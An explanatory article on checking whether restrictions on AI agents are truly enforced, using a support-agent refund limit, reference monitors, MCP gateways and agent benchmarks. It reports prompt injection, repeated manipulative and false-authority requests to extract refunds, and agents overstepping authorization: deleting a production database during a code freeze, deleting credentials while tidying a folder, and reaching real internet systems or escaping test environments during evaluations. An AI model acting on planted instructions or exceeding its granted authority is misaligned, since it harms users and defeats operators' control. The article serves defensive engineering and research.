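# Verifying that restrictions on AI agents are enforced at the source

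## How an agent's request becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program carries out the actions the model proposes and returns the results to the model. Companies use agents to answer customers, edit code and query databases, and increasingly to do things that are hard to undo, such as sending email or moving money. So the people who deploy an agent usually set restrictions, which are statements that certain effects must not happen through the agent, such as "The agent never deletes customer records."

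A restriction can be written down without being enforced. To verify that it is enforced, an engineer has to find the enforcement point, which is the component that allows or blocks the restricted action when the model proposes it. The engineer then has to check that this component works and that no path bypasses it. Finding the enforcement point requires some knowledge of how a model's output leads to a change in the world.

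### The refund example

Take an online shop with a support agent. A customer signs in and chats with the agent about a late or broken delivery. The shop sets two restrictions:

- The agent may read only the current customer's orders.
- The agent may refund at most $100 per order.

The limit is per order, so the refunds the agent causes on one order can't total more than $100. Two refunds of $60 break the restriction, although each is under the limit. Whatever checks the limit therefore needs a record of earlier refunds. The reading restriction depends on who the current customer is, which an order number doesn't show.

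The shop gives the model one tool that looks up an order and another that issues a refund. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes refunds for lost orders among its examples of tools. A database holds the orders, and a payment service moves the money. Both are downstream systems, meaning they hold a resource and carry out actions on it. The downstream system is "the source" at which a restriction might apply.

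### The path of a tool call

The shop's software first assembles the model's input from the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions), the customer's message and a definition of each tool. Each definition consists of a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. OpenAI inserts these definitions into the system message, so a tool reaches the model as text. The shop can already decline to forward a message at this stage, or leave the refund tool off the list.

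The model then writes a reply to the customer or produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. For example, it might call the refund tool with an order number and the amount 80. No money has moved yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). At this step, only the model could refuse the refund, by writing that it cannot give one and making no call.

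Next comes the harness, the software around the model that passes its proposed actions to tools and returns the results. In the loop Anthropic documents, the application sends a request to the model. If the reply's stop reason signals tool use, the application runs each requested tool and sends the results back with the conversation so far. It repeats this until a reply arrives with a different stop reason. Any code between reading the reply and running the tool can block the call. It could compare the amount with 100, or hold the call until a staff member approves it.

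Someone has to write such code. The ready-made loop in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* runs tools whenever the model calls them, and the documentation recommends the manual loop for developers who want human approval or conditional execution. Some tools, such as web search and code execution, can also run on Anthropic's servers, usually before any reply reaches the shop. The shop can choose whether to enable these tools, but its harness can't inspect each call.

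The tool may be a function in the same program as the harness. Its developer can make it refuse some requests, or can take choices away from the model. OpenAI advises against asking the model for arguments that the application already knows. For example, if earlier steps have fixed the order number, the refund function should get it from the developer's code rather than from the model. The shop could likewise take the customer's identity from the login session.

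Agents reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for messages between an agent's software and the programs that offer tools. Anthropic popularized MCP in November 2024, and the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard. MCP's main development kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). An MCP client, part of the harness, requests a list of tools from an MCP server. When the model selects a tool, the client sends its name and arguments to the server, which runs the tool and replies.

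Several parties can refuse a request before it becomes an action. *Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, strongly recommends that a human always be able to deny a call ("should"), and requires servers to validate inputs, implement proper access controls and limit the rate of calls ("must"). Writing these rules into the specification does not enforce them at run time. The server's developer has to decide what proper access control means for refunds and then write the code for it. The NSA quotes MCP's own documentation as saying that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

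A company can also place a gateway between client and server. Since July 2026, MCP requests sent over HTTP have carried the tool's name in a header, which lets a gateway authorize a request without parsing its body, according to Model Context Protocol. A gateway that reads only the name can block all refunds, but it cannot distinguish an $80 refund from an $800 one. To do that, it must read the amount from the body or from an optional second header, if the server's developer has the amount copied there. The server can also answer a call by requesting confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with an answer attached. The server receives only what the client sends back, so the confirmation is reliable only if the client actually asks someone.

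To reach the payment service, the tool needs a credential, such as a key or token that identifies the caller. The model doesn't need to see this credential. Narrow permissions on it can block an action that every earlier component let through, but if the permissions are broad, the downstream system may have no grounds to reject the action. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, describes a common mistake in which a tool meant to read one user's documents connects through a privileged account that can open everyone's. If the shop's lookup tool connects this way, the database receives a valid request from a valid account no matter which customer's order the model specifies. The NSA reports a real case with the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site. Users gave its tools blanket access to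 act for them, which let malicious or compromised tools copy material from private repositories into public ones.

Using MCP does not guarantee that a server checks credentials. Authorization was optional under the protocol when the NSA wrote about it in May 2026. The July version tightened how clients obtain and use credentials, but the guidance in Model Context Protocol still allows for servers that do not authenticate anyone.

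The payment service then receives an order number, an amount and a credential, but none of the conversation. It can check whether the credential is valid, whether the credential's account may issue refunds and whether this refund breaks any of the service's rules. If the service accepts the request, the money moves. After that, no component can block the refund, and staff can only try to get the money back.

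Finally, the result or refusal returns through the tool and the harness to the model. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. This is sensible when the error is a badly formatted date, but it also means that a refusal rarely ends the attempt. After the service rejects $150, the model can propose $100 and then another $50, or try a different tool. An enforcement point therefore has to decide correctly on every call, including repeated variations on a call it has already blocked.

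### Prompt injection

The text that reaches the model this way may come from someone other than the shop or an honest customer. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that the model will read as part of its task. The security news site The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data. It suggests viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its authority for the outsider's benefit.

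Whether an injection sways the model is a separate question from whether it changes anything downstream. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, separates the two at the point where the model's decision reaches the operating system. On this view, an attacker who has captured the model gains nothing if the execution layer refuses the action, and even a perfectly aligned model can do harm if nothing around it limits what it can do. "Gains nothing" is a little strong for the shop, since an attacker who controls the support agent can still collect every refund that the rules allow. The organizers of the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin made a similar distinction in 2026, when they excluded jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary from their new coding-agent category. This separation makes verification possible, because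 an engineer can check what the payment service will do with a request for $150 without first predicting what the model will do with every sentence anyone might send it.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Security engineers worked on a similar problem long before language models existed. In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force considered how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might write a hostile program. Keeping outsiders out doesn't protect against such a user, who already has legitimate access, or against a model that already has the shop's tools.

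The panel's report, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building systems around a reference monitor. This is a component that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user or program may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper proof, since a program that can alter the checker can authorize itself.
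- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, so it was a kind of reference monitor. But programs called on the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system could be considered the real checker, but with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to examine completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

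Agent software can fail in the same way. Rashidi describes a flaw, since patched, in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The program asked the user whether to trust a project, but older versions could run the project's code before the user answered.

Anderson's second requirement is close to a now-standard principle called complete mediation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles and states it in the first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder also drew two consequences from it that bear directly on agents, and OWASP now cites the principle in its advice on agents.

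One consequence is that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Anderson likewise assumed that users had been positively identified and left that task outside the reference monitor. In the shop, a database that checks every query still cannot keep the agent to the current customer's orders if all the queries arrive under one shared account. The other consequence is that designs that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check deserve scepticism, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised, because the authority may have changed since. Model Context Protocol includes similar advice about identifiers that a model carries from one call to the next, such as a shopping basket number. The identifier is only a name, so an authenticated server should check the caller's right to use it each time. An order number is also only a name and needs the same check.

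Anderson's classical matrix of permissions has a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and entries such as "read" or "write". In the example, the restriction "this customer's orders, read only" fits easily into such a matrix, but "at most $100 in total per order" does not, because whether a refund is allowed depends on its amount and on earlier refunds for that order. For rules of this sort, *Basic Principles of Information Protection* describes a protected subsystem, a set of programs that alone have direct access to some data and that outsiders can use only through fixed entry points. A refund service could be built this way, with a running total for each order that no other program can access directly.

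### Four places to write the limit

The shop could write its $100 limit in any of four places along the path:

- In the prompt, as a sentence in the system prompt telling the model never to refund more than $100 on an order.
- In a filter, a separate program or second model that reads the agent's messages and proposed actions, or its logs afterwards, and looks for refunds over the limit.
- In the agent's tool software, as a comparison that the harness, the refund tool or a gateway makes before passing the request on.
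- In the downstream system, as a rule that the payment service applies to every refund request it receives under the agent's credential.

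## What separates an enforced restriction from a decorative one

The shop could write "at most $100 per order" in any of these four places, and its documentation would read the same whichever it chose. The places differ in what happens when the model proposes a $150 refund.

### The definition

Let *u* be a model output, *E*(*u*) the effects that the surrounding system produces from it, and *F* the set of forbidden effects. A restriction is enforced if no possible *u* leads to an effect in *F*:

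for every *u*, *E*(*u*) ∩ *F* = ∅

"Every *u*" includes text the model is very unlikely to write and text an attacker has steered it into writing. For the refund limit, *u* has to cover everything the model outputs about an order, across all conversations, because two $60 refunds together exceed the limit. *E* also depends on things other than the model, such as the payment service's settings and the refunds already on record. A claim of enforcement therefore rests on assumptions about those things, and whoever makes the claim should state them.

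An output is bad if it leads to a forbidden effect. The shop can reduce violations with a prompt rule, which changes the probability of each output *u* so that the model is less likely to write bad ones. It can also enforce the restriction by changing how the system turns outputs into effects (*E*), so that bad outputs no longer cause the forbidden effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manipulative message gets a $150 refund out of the agent once in 100 attempts, and that a firm instruction in the system prompt cuts this to once in 10,000. Someone who sends the message 10,000 times still has about a 63% chance of getting at least one such refund, if the attempts are independent. If the payment service rejects any refund that would bring an order's total refunds above $100, the chance is zero however often the attacker tries.

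*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a client's systems), puts this argument formally. If every proposed action passes through a check on whether its target is in scope, the probability of an out-of-scope action is zero for any model, even one that an adversary fully controls. If the scope appears only in the prompt, the probability is at least the rate at which the model proposes out-of-scope actions, which depends on how often prompt injection succeeds. The zero is a deduction from the premise that the check works and covers every action, not a measured result.

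In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) prove a theorem about enforcing restrictions on penetration-testing agents. They write the client's terms as a "contract" that covers permitted targets, allowed and forbidden kinds of effect, budgets, and where findings may go. A monitor checks each proposed effect against the contract and the effects it has already allowed, then allows or denies it. The theorem states that for any finite sequence of proposals, the effects the monitor allows satisfy the contract.

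The proof is a short induction. Before the agent does anything, the record of effects is empty and satisfies the contract. At each later step, a denial leaves the record unchanged, and the monitor allows an effect only if the record would still satisfy the contract with that effect added. In the shop example, suppose the model proposes refunds of $60, $60 and $40 on one order. The monitor allows the first, denies the second because the total would reach $120, and allows the third, which brings the total to exactly $100. The proof doesn't depend on why the model proposes an effect, so it holds for both confused and hostile models.

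David and colleagues verified the core theorem with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean can't check that a real deployment matches the mathematics. For that, engineers have to show that the monitor receives a correct description of every relevant effect, and that no effect happens before the monitor decides or after it refuses. The trusted base includes the monitor, the points where it intercepts effects, and the contract, but not the model.

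### Advisory rules and decorative ones

A prompt rule that only makes a bad output less likely is advisory. Using one is acceptable, and for some aims there is little alternative. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) gives the example of preventing sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree too readily. Researchers are still working out what counts as sycophancy, so the best available methods only reduce its likelihood.

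Baracaldo objects to using prompts for access control and calls the practice "Pretty Please policy enforcement". Developers write a policy into the system prompt, sometimes with examples of good and bad behaviour, and rely on the model to comply. They can try this with any policy because it requires only a prompt, and the result can look like enforcement. Baracaldo attributes one incident to this practice, in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. An access rule that denied the agent permission to delete would not have depended on how the agent interpreted those instructions.

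An advisory rule becomes decorative when someone presents it as a control, even if the software stays the same. The shop's refund sentence is advisory when its developers describe it as guidance for the model, but it becomes decorative if the shop cites it to an auditor as evidence that the agent cannot refund more than $100. The false claim can itself cause harm, because a manager who believes the cap is enforced may see no danger in giving the agent a credential that can refund any amount.

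### Where a check sits and how it decides

Moving a check out of the prompt does not by itself make it enforcement. Baracaldo classifies mechanisms by where they sit and, separately, by whether they are "hard" (deterministic, often with guarantees) or "soft" (dependent on a model, with none). The refund check could take any of these forms:

| | Fixed rule | A model's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
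| In the harness | Code compares the amount with 100 before it runs the refund tool | A second model reads the conversation and decides whether the refund looks justified |
| In the payment service | The service adds the amount to the order's total and rejects anything over 100 | A fraud model scores each request and the service rejects high scores |

A check's position determines which proposals reach it, and whether it judges those correctly depends on how it decides. An attacker can look for a request that the second model or the fraud model will accept. Such a check is not decorative, since something outside the agent's own model can stop the refund, but it falls short of the definition because some bad outputs still get through. A fixed rule can fall short too. The harness code in the table checks each refund amount separately, so it allows two refunds of $60, and it doesn't check refunds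 that reach the payment service by another route.

David and colleagues use both kinds of check. One layer inspects the intent and content of requests, and they claim only best-effort protection for it. Another applies the contract's fixed rules, and the theorem covers only this layer. They keep the first layer because it can catch some abuse that the fixed rules don't describe, such as an attack hidden inside a permitted request.

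A person can also make the decision. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorization system for agents in which a monitor checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but doesn't check whether the reviewer judged correctly. The shop could therefore enforce "no refund over $100 without staff approval", but whether the approved refunds are justified would still depend on the staff.

A check can also be in the right place and apply a fixed rule but stop nothing, because someone has set it to record violations rather than block them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates "mediation", which means observing an action and evaluating the policy, from "enforcement", which means blocking, changing or reversing the action. The definition above is stricter and doesn't count reversal as enforcement, because a refund has still happened even if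 the shop later recovers the money.

### Which paths run through the check

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the position of a check determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. Fatmi's *Faramesh* (2026) applies this idea in an authorization layer of the same name, which sits between agents and the systems they act on. The layer converts each proposed action into a standard form and returns permit, defer or deny.

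Fatmi calls the layer correctly placed if every action with outside effects causally depends on the layer's decision. Fatmi then proves a lemma that agents cannot bypass the layer if and only if it lies on the execution path of every such action. The two-sentence proof is that execution depends on the layer's decision if every path runs through the layer, and any path that does not is a bypass.

This is close to true by definition, but it means an engineer should look for every path to the forbidden effect. The shop's agent might have a refund tool, a code-execution tool with network access, and an old version of the refund tool that nobody removed. A limit in the current refund tool applies only to refunds made with that tool. Similarly, *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors placed where the harness passes calls to tools capture only the actions that the agent declares.

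The lemma protects the shop only if, among other premises, a denial actually stops the action. Fatmi assumes that executors, the components that carry out actions, follow the layer's decisions, yet leaves tool implementations outside the trusted base. If the guarantee depends on a tool following those decisions, the tool belongs in the trusted base. Fatmi suggests issuing a narrow credential only after a permit, so that a tool that bypasses a denial lacks the credential it needs to act. If the shop's refund tool permanently holds a broad payment credential, however, it could bypass a denial and the payment service would still pay. Faramesh also has a "shadow mode" that records decisions without enforcing them. In that mode, every action could still come after a decision, as the placement condition seems to require, but the layer would block nothing.

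Another premise is that every path to a tool is covered by the restriction. Fatmi tested this on a single workstation, with an executor built to require proof of authorization. It rejected all 10,000 direct calls to a tool and all 10,000 calls through a different client library. But Fatmi also reports "coverage", defined as one minus the share of attempts that executed without valid authorization, of 0.9993 in normal operation and 0.9987 with bypass attempts included. Taken literally, this means that 7 and 13 of every 10,000 attempts ran without valid authorization, which is hard to reconcile with the executor rejecting every call in the other tests. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberately injected faults, malformed requests and probes, so the measure may count attempts that the executor refused. If any of them did run, the restriction was not enforced, even with coverage this close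 to 1. The test also provides little evidence about ordinary tools that don't require such proof.

The standard form must also include everything that matters to the rule, as Fatmi acknowledges. If it records the amount but not the currency, a refund of 100 pounds looks the same as a refund of 100 dollars. Limits on totals can fail for another reason. In Fatmi's implementation notes, the system updates its spending records only after it permits an action. If the layer evaluates a $60 refund and a $50 refund on the same order at the same moment, both evaluations could use a total of zero, and both refunds could pass. Faramesh's protection against duplicates detects only identical actions, and Fatmi accepts that some such race conditions will remain. Agenra deducts from the quota before the tool runs, so a call evaluated after the deduction is checked against the reduced amount.

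*Stop Means Stop* (2026) addresses a more basic objection, that such arguments only prove that a gate which enforces a rule enforces the rule. The paper concedes that its guarantee holds only if every effect passes through the gate, and it supports this condition with a demonstration rather than a proof. The experimenters put a gate and the agent's tools in an isolated network where the gate was the only way out. Approved calls went through, while the operating system refused a tool that tried to connect directly. They repeated this with five agent frameworks. This is better evidence than a promise that every tool will call the gate, because a tool that doesn't call it has no other way out of the network.

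A check at a lower level of the system can cover more paths but have less information. David and colleagues point out that a monitor in the operating system's kernel can detect which server a program contacts, but encryption hides whether the request reads data or changes it. Encryption would also hide a refund's amount. The payment service is better placed to check refunds because every refund it pays passes through it, and it has to read the amount to pay it.

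Fatmi goes further and argues that identity systems and checks inside individual tools cannot replace a dedicated authorization layer. The placement lemma doesn't establish that for the refund limit. If one payment service issues and checks every refund, it already sits on every path to a refund. Fatmi objects that with checks inside tools, rules differ from tool to tool and decisions leave no common record to re-examine later. Those are real problems for a company with many tools, but they don't let the agent get around this limit.

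### Enforcing the wrong rule

Engineers enforce a written version of *F*, which may differ from what anyone meant. If a developer codes the shop's limit as "no refund above $100", the payment service can enforce that rule perfectly and still let the agent refund $60 twice. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that its guarantee assumes the policy faithfully represents what the user intended, and that the guarantee does not cover unsafe actions the policy permits. Fatmi also lists policy correctness as a non-goal.

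In a hypothetical example from David and colleagues, a client asks an agent to test all subdomains of its website. This leaves unclear whether the agent may test a subdomain that points to another company's servers or to a private address inside the client's network, and whether it may follow a redirect to a different domain. Someone must settle these questions before a monitor can enforce the restriction, whereas a restriction written in a prompt leaves the model to settle them as they arise. The rules given to a monitor can also be too strict. The paper's sample contract denies all access to local files, so an agent could not read a cached file it needed until someone added a rule.

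### Untested rules, manifests and terms of service

Suppose the shop's agent has run for a year without exceeding the refund limit. That record is equally consistent with a limit enforced by the payment service and with a well-behaved model that has an unlimited credential. The record does help estimate how likely a violation is. If 3,000 independent conversations produced no violation, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1% for similar conversations, but it can't apply that figure to messages designed to break the rule. A restriction can also be enforced even if nobody has ever triggered it. If the agent's only database account lacks permission to delete records, the ban on deletion holds from the first day, as long as the database applies its permissions correctly.

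A website's permission manifest is harder to classify as enforced or decorative, because the answer depends on whose system is in question. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file in which site owners state what visiting agents may do. An owner could forbid agents from clicking certain buttons, limit them to ten posts an hour or require a human to confirm an action. The proposal is modeled on robots.txt, a file site owners have used since 1994 to tell web crawlers which pages to avoid. Major search engines generally respect robots.txt, but data scrapers often don't.

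Marro and colleagues deliberately prescribe no enforcement mechanism for their manifest. They argue that mandatory enforcement would burden small sites, that a format limited to permissions is easier to keep stable, and that enforcement technology will change anyway. An agent can ignore the manifest, so for the site owner it is advisory. Its designers openly describe it as a way to coordinate with agents that are willing to comply, so it is not decorative, but it would become decorative if a site owner cited it as proof that agents cannot post.

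The company that runs the agent can turn part of the same file into an enforced restriction. Marro and colleagues describe browser software that checks the manifest before each click and blocks forbidden ones, regardless of the model's output. This works for rules about particular page elements. A guideline such as "do not impersonate an administrator" doesn't correspond to a single button, so the software passes it to the model as prompt text. Even an enforced rule has to cover the effect the site owner cares about. If the agent also has a tool that sends web requests directly, blocking clicks on the "Post" button may not prevent posts. The person who runs the agent can also switch the checks off, so the site owner still has no guarantee that the restrictions are enforced.

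Terms of service can forbid things without any technical mechanism. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The providers generally gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for its correctness and legality. Such terms determine who bears a loss and may deter people from misusing an agent, but they leave *E* unchanged. Some have an indirect effect. OpenAI's terms protect business customers against certain legal claims, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features, which gives customers a reason to keep those features on. The features still do any blocking. Terms of service do allocate liability, but they are decorative when someone offers them as the answer to what stops the agent.

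### A test environment declared isolated

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find hidden information in a fictional network and were told in every prompt that they had no internet access, but misconfigurations in test environments built by an outside partner had left the internet open. The isolation the testers relied on was decorative, because nothing except the models' own choices stopped them from connecting.

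The sentence in the prompt was weaker than an ordinary advisory rule because it stated that the model had no internet access, rather than asking it to stay off the internet. A model that believed this had less reason to hold back when it found a real system. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, attributed much of the behaviour to this false belief. The September assessment corrected that account, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence to the contrary. The correction matters for judging the models but not for judging whether the isolation was enforced, because the connection was open whether a model was mistaken or reckless.

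One model stopped when it concluded its target was real. Anthropic then re-ran the model from earlier points in the transcript, and it continued in most of those runs. Whether it stopped depended on which *u* it happened to produce.

Other incidents from the same summer involved different failures. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so a barrier existed but was wrongly assumed to have no exploitable flaw. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately gave the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the lack of an internet barrier was not the fault there.

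The false declaration in Anthropic's tests went uncorrected for months. The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, and Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, when a review found signs of internet access. According to the July account, there was a misunderstanding between the company and its partner, and neither knew the connection was open. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that carefully checking every internet path before the tests began would have helped expose the problem sooner.

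## Rules written into the prompt

The easiest way for the shop to set its refund limit is to write "Never refund more than $100 on one order" in the system prompt. The model computes the probability of each possible next word from its whole input, so both this rule and the customer's complaint affect the result. Developers train models to follow instructions, usually giving the system prompt priority over what users write, so the rule can make a $150 refund much less likely. But no separate step checks the rule before the refund call goes out.

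Coding agents also take rules from a file in the project's repository, where developers keep standing instructions such as "don't edit the database migrations". The harness copies the file's text into the model's input, so the rules affect the model in the same way as a chat message, even though a file looks more permanent. The file doesn't remove any of the agent's permissions, so an agent that could edit the migrations before someone wrote the rule can still edit them afterwards.

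### How much a written rule achieves

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such text. Its benchmark, OverEager-Gen, gives coding agents harmless requests and records whether they do more than the user authorized. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five files.

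The researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" block stating what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the scenarios with the block and in 13 (17.1%) without it. Removing the block raised the rate of overstepping from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

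So the written scope reduced overstepping, though by how much is uncertain. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand. In a larger set, where they also varied the wording, files and distractions, removing the block raised GLM-4.6's overstepping rate by only 2.6 percentage points. The result of 0 out of 76 is also consistent with a true rate of up to 4.8%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

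Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a larger effect. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, and later made a request they could fulfil only by breaking it. The models made the forbidden call in 47% of runs without the rule and in none of the 189 runs with the rule visible. But these were plain requests, and other experiments have put models under more pressure to break the rule.

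### When the forbidden tool fits the task best

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested whether a prompt can keep an agent away from tools outside its role. Each of 200 tasks gave the model a role in one area, such as analytics, and a request that called for a tool from another, such as payments. The tasks came in four kinds, with 50 of each:

- requests that named the forbidden operation
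- requests that implied it without naming it
- requests that claimed special authority, such as a supposed chief financial officer demanding an urgent $5,000 refund
- requests that began with a harmless step and then moved to a forbidden one

Uppala ran every task under three conditions. In the first, the model saw all 71 to 182 tools from both areas, with no guidance. In the second, it saw the same tools, but the system prompt listed the permitted ones by name and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model selected a forbidden tool.

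| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

The allowlist cut Llama's rate by more than nine tenths and Qwen's by less than a quarter. All three models received the same template, so a developer could not have predicted this difference from the prompt. Results also varied by type of request. With the allowlist in place, claims of authority still worked on Haiku 22% of the time, while two-step requests never worked. Uppala suggests that training rewards models for completing tasks, which favours choosing the most relevant tool whether or not it is permitted. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

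These percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent would do. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are small models from 2024, and Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. Uppala tried only one prompt template, and a better-written prompt might have worked better. The most serious limit is that Uppala forced the models to call a tool on every task. A model could decline only by picking a permitted tool that didn't fit the request, whereas the shop's agent can tell the customer no.

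Uppala later let the models choose whether to call a tool, and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the prompt to restrict it, Haiku made no call on 99 of them, so much of its 11.5% may come from having been forced to call a tool. Llama made no call on 13 requests and Qwen on 35, though the calls they did make were not necessarily forbidden.

### The proxy's two checks

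The proxy sits between the agent and the MCP servers that run the tools. Its registry assigns each tool a category, such as payments or analytics, and its policy file lists the categories each role may use. The agent's software identifies itself with a signed token that contains its role.

When the agent's software requests the list of tools, the proxy verifies the token, looks up the role and returns only the tools in permitted categories, so an analytics agent never sees the refund tool. When a call arrives, the proxy checks the named tool against the role's categories again before passing the call on.

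The zeros in the table come from the first check. The model had to select a tool from a list with no forbidden ones, so no selection could count as a violation. This would be true of any model, which is why Uppala describes the result as holding by design. Enforcement depends on the second check, because a model can still write the name of a tool missing from its list, either by guessing or by copying it from a planted instruction. Removing the tool from the list makes such a call unlikely, and the second check blocks it. The 200 tasks measured which tool the model selected, so they provide little evidence about how well the second check works.

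Uppala's guarantee depends on the assumptions that whoever issues the tokens is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the registry. Like a gateway that reads only the tool's name, the proxy ignores the amount of a refund, so it could not apply the shop's $100 limit to a support agent that needs the refund tool.

### What 20 attempts would do

A rate of 11.5% may sound tolerable until someone tries repeatedly. If each attempt has an 11.5% chance of producing a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in 20 attempts is

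1 − (1 − 0.115)^20 ≈ 0.91

or about 91%. At Llama's 4.0% it is 56%, and at Qwen's 37.0% it is over 99.9%.

The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful. Haiku chose a forbidden tool on 11.5% of 200 different tasks, each tried once. Uppala also set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most probable output, so sending the same request again should produce nearly the same answer. Someone who picked one of the 200 requests at random and sent it 20 times would still have about an 11.5% chance of success.

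Most deployed agents use some randomness, so repetition helps an attacker more than that. Suppose request *i* succeeds with probability *p_i* each time, and these probabilities average 11.5%. The chance that at least one of 20 tries at a randomly chosen request succeeds is the average of 1 − (1 − *p_i*)^20. This average reaches 91% only if every request is equally likely to succeed, and is lower if some nearly always fail.

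An attacker can also do better than 91% by learning which requests work. Claims of authority succeeded against Haiku 22% of the time, and 20 independent attempts at that rate would give a 99% chance of at least one violation. The 91% is a rough estimate for someone who makes 20 varied requests and learns nothing from the results. These corrections don't help the shop much if it has thousands of customers and needs the limit to hold for all of them.

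### Pressure from ordinary work

A rule can also fail when nobody is trying to break it. The shop's prompt might contain both "never refund more than $100 on one order" and "resolve every complaint in a single conversation". When a customer's $140 lamp arrives broken, the model may not be able to follow both. The developers can add a sentence saying which instruction takes priority, but the model still has to weigh that sentence along with the rest of the prompt.

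Sometimes the task itself is enough to lead an agent to break a rule. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's own report that it did so "without permission during an active code and action freeze", so the agent could evidently describe the rule after breaking it.

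Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, studied such failures with a benchmark called AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorized, and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions would exceed the user's authorization. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, but does not authorize it to post there from the user's account. The test environment made every unauthorized action technically possible, but the agent could also finish each task without one.

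The researchers ran all the tasks with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of them. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for GLM 5.3.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary pressure caused more violations than malicious instructions did. They built 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure came from a planted instruction or from something innocent. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the planted instruction and 23.5% of runs with the innocent pressure. Screening out attacks would therefore leave many violations in place. The comparison doesn't show that innocent pressure is more dangerous than a determined attacker, because the planted instructions were fixed in advance.

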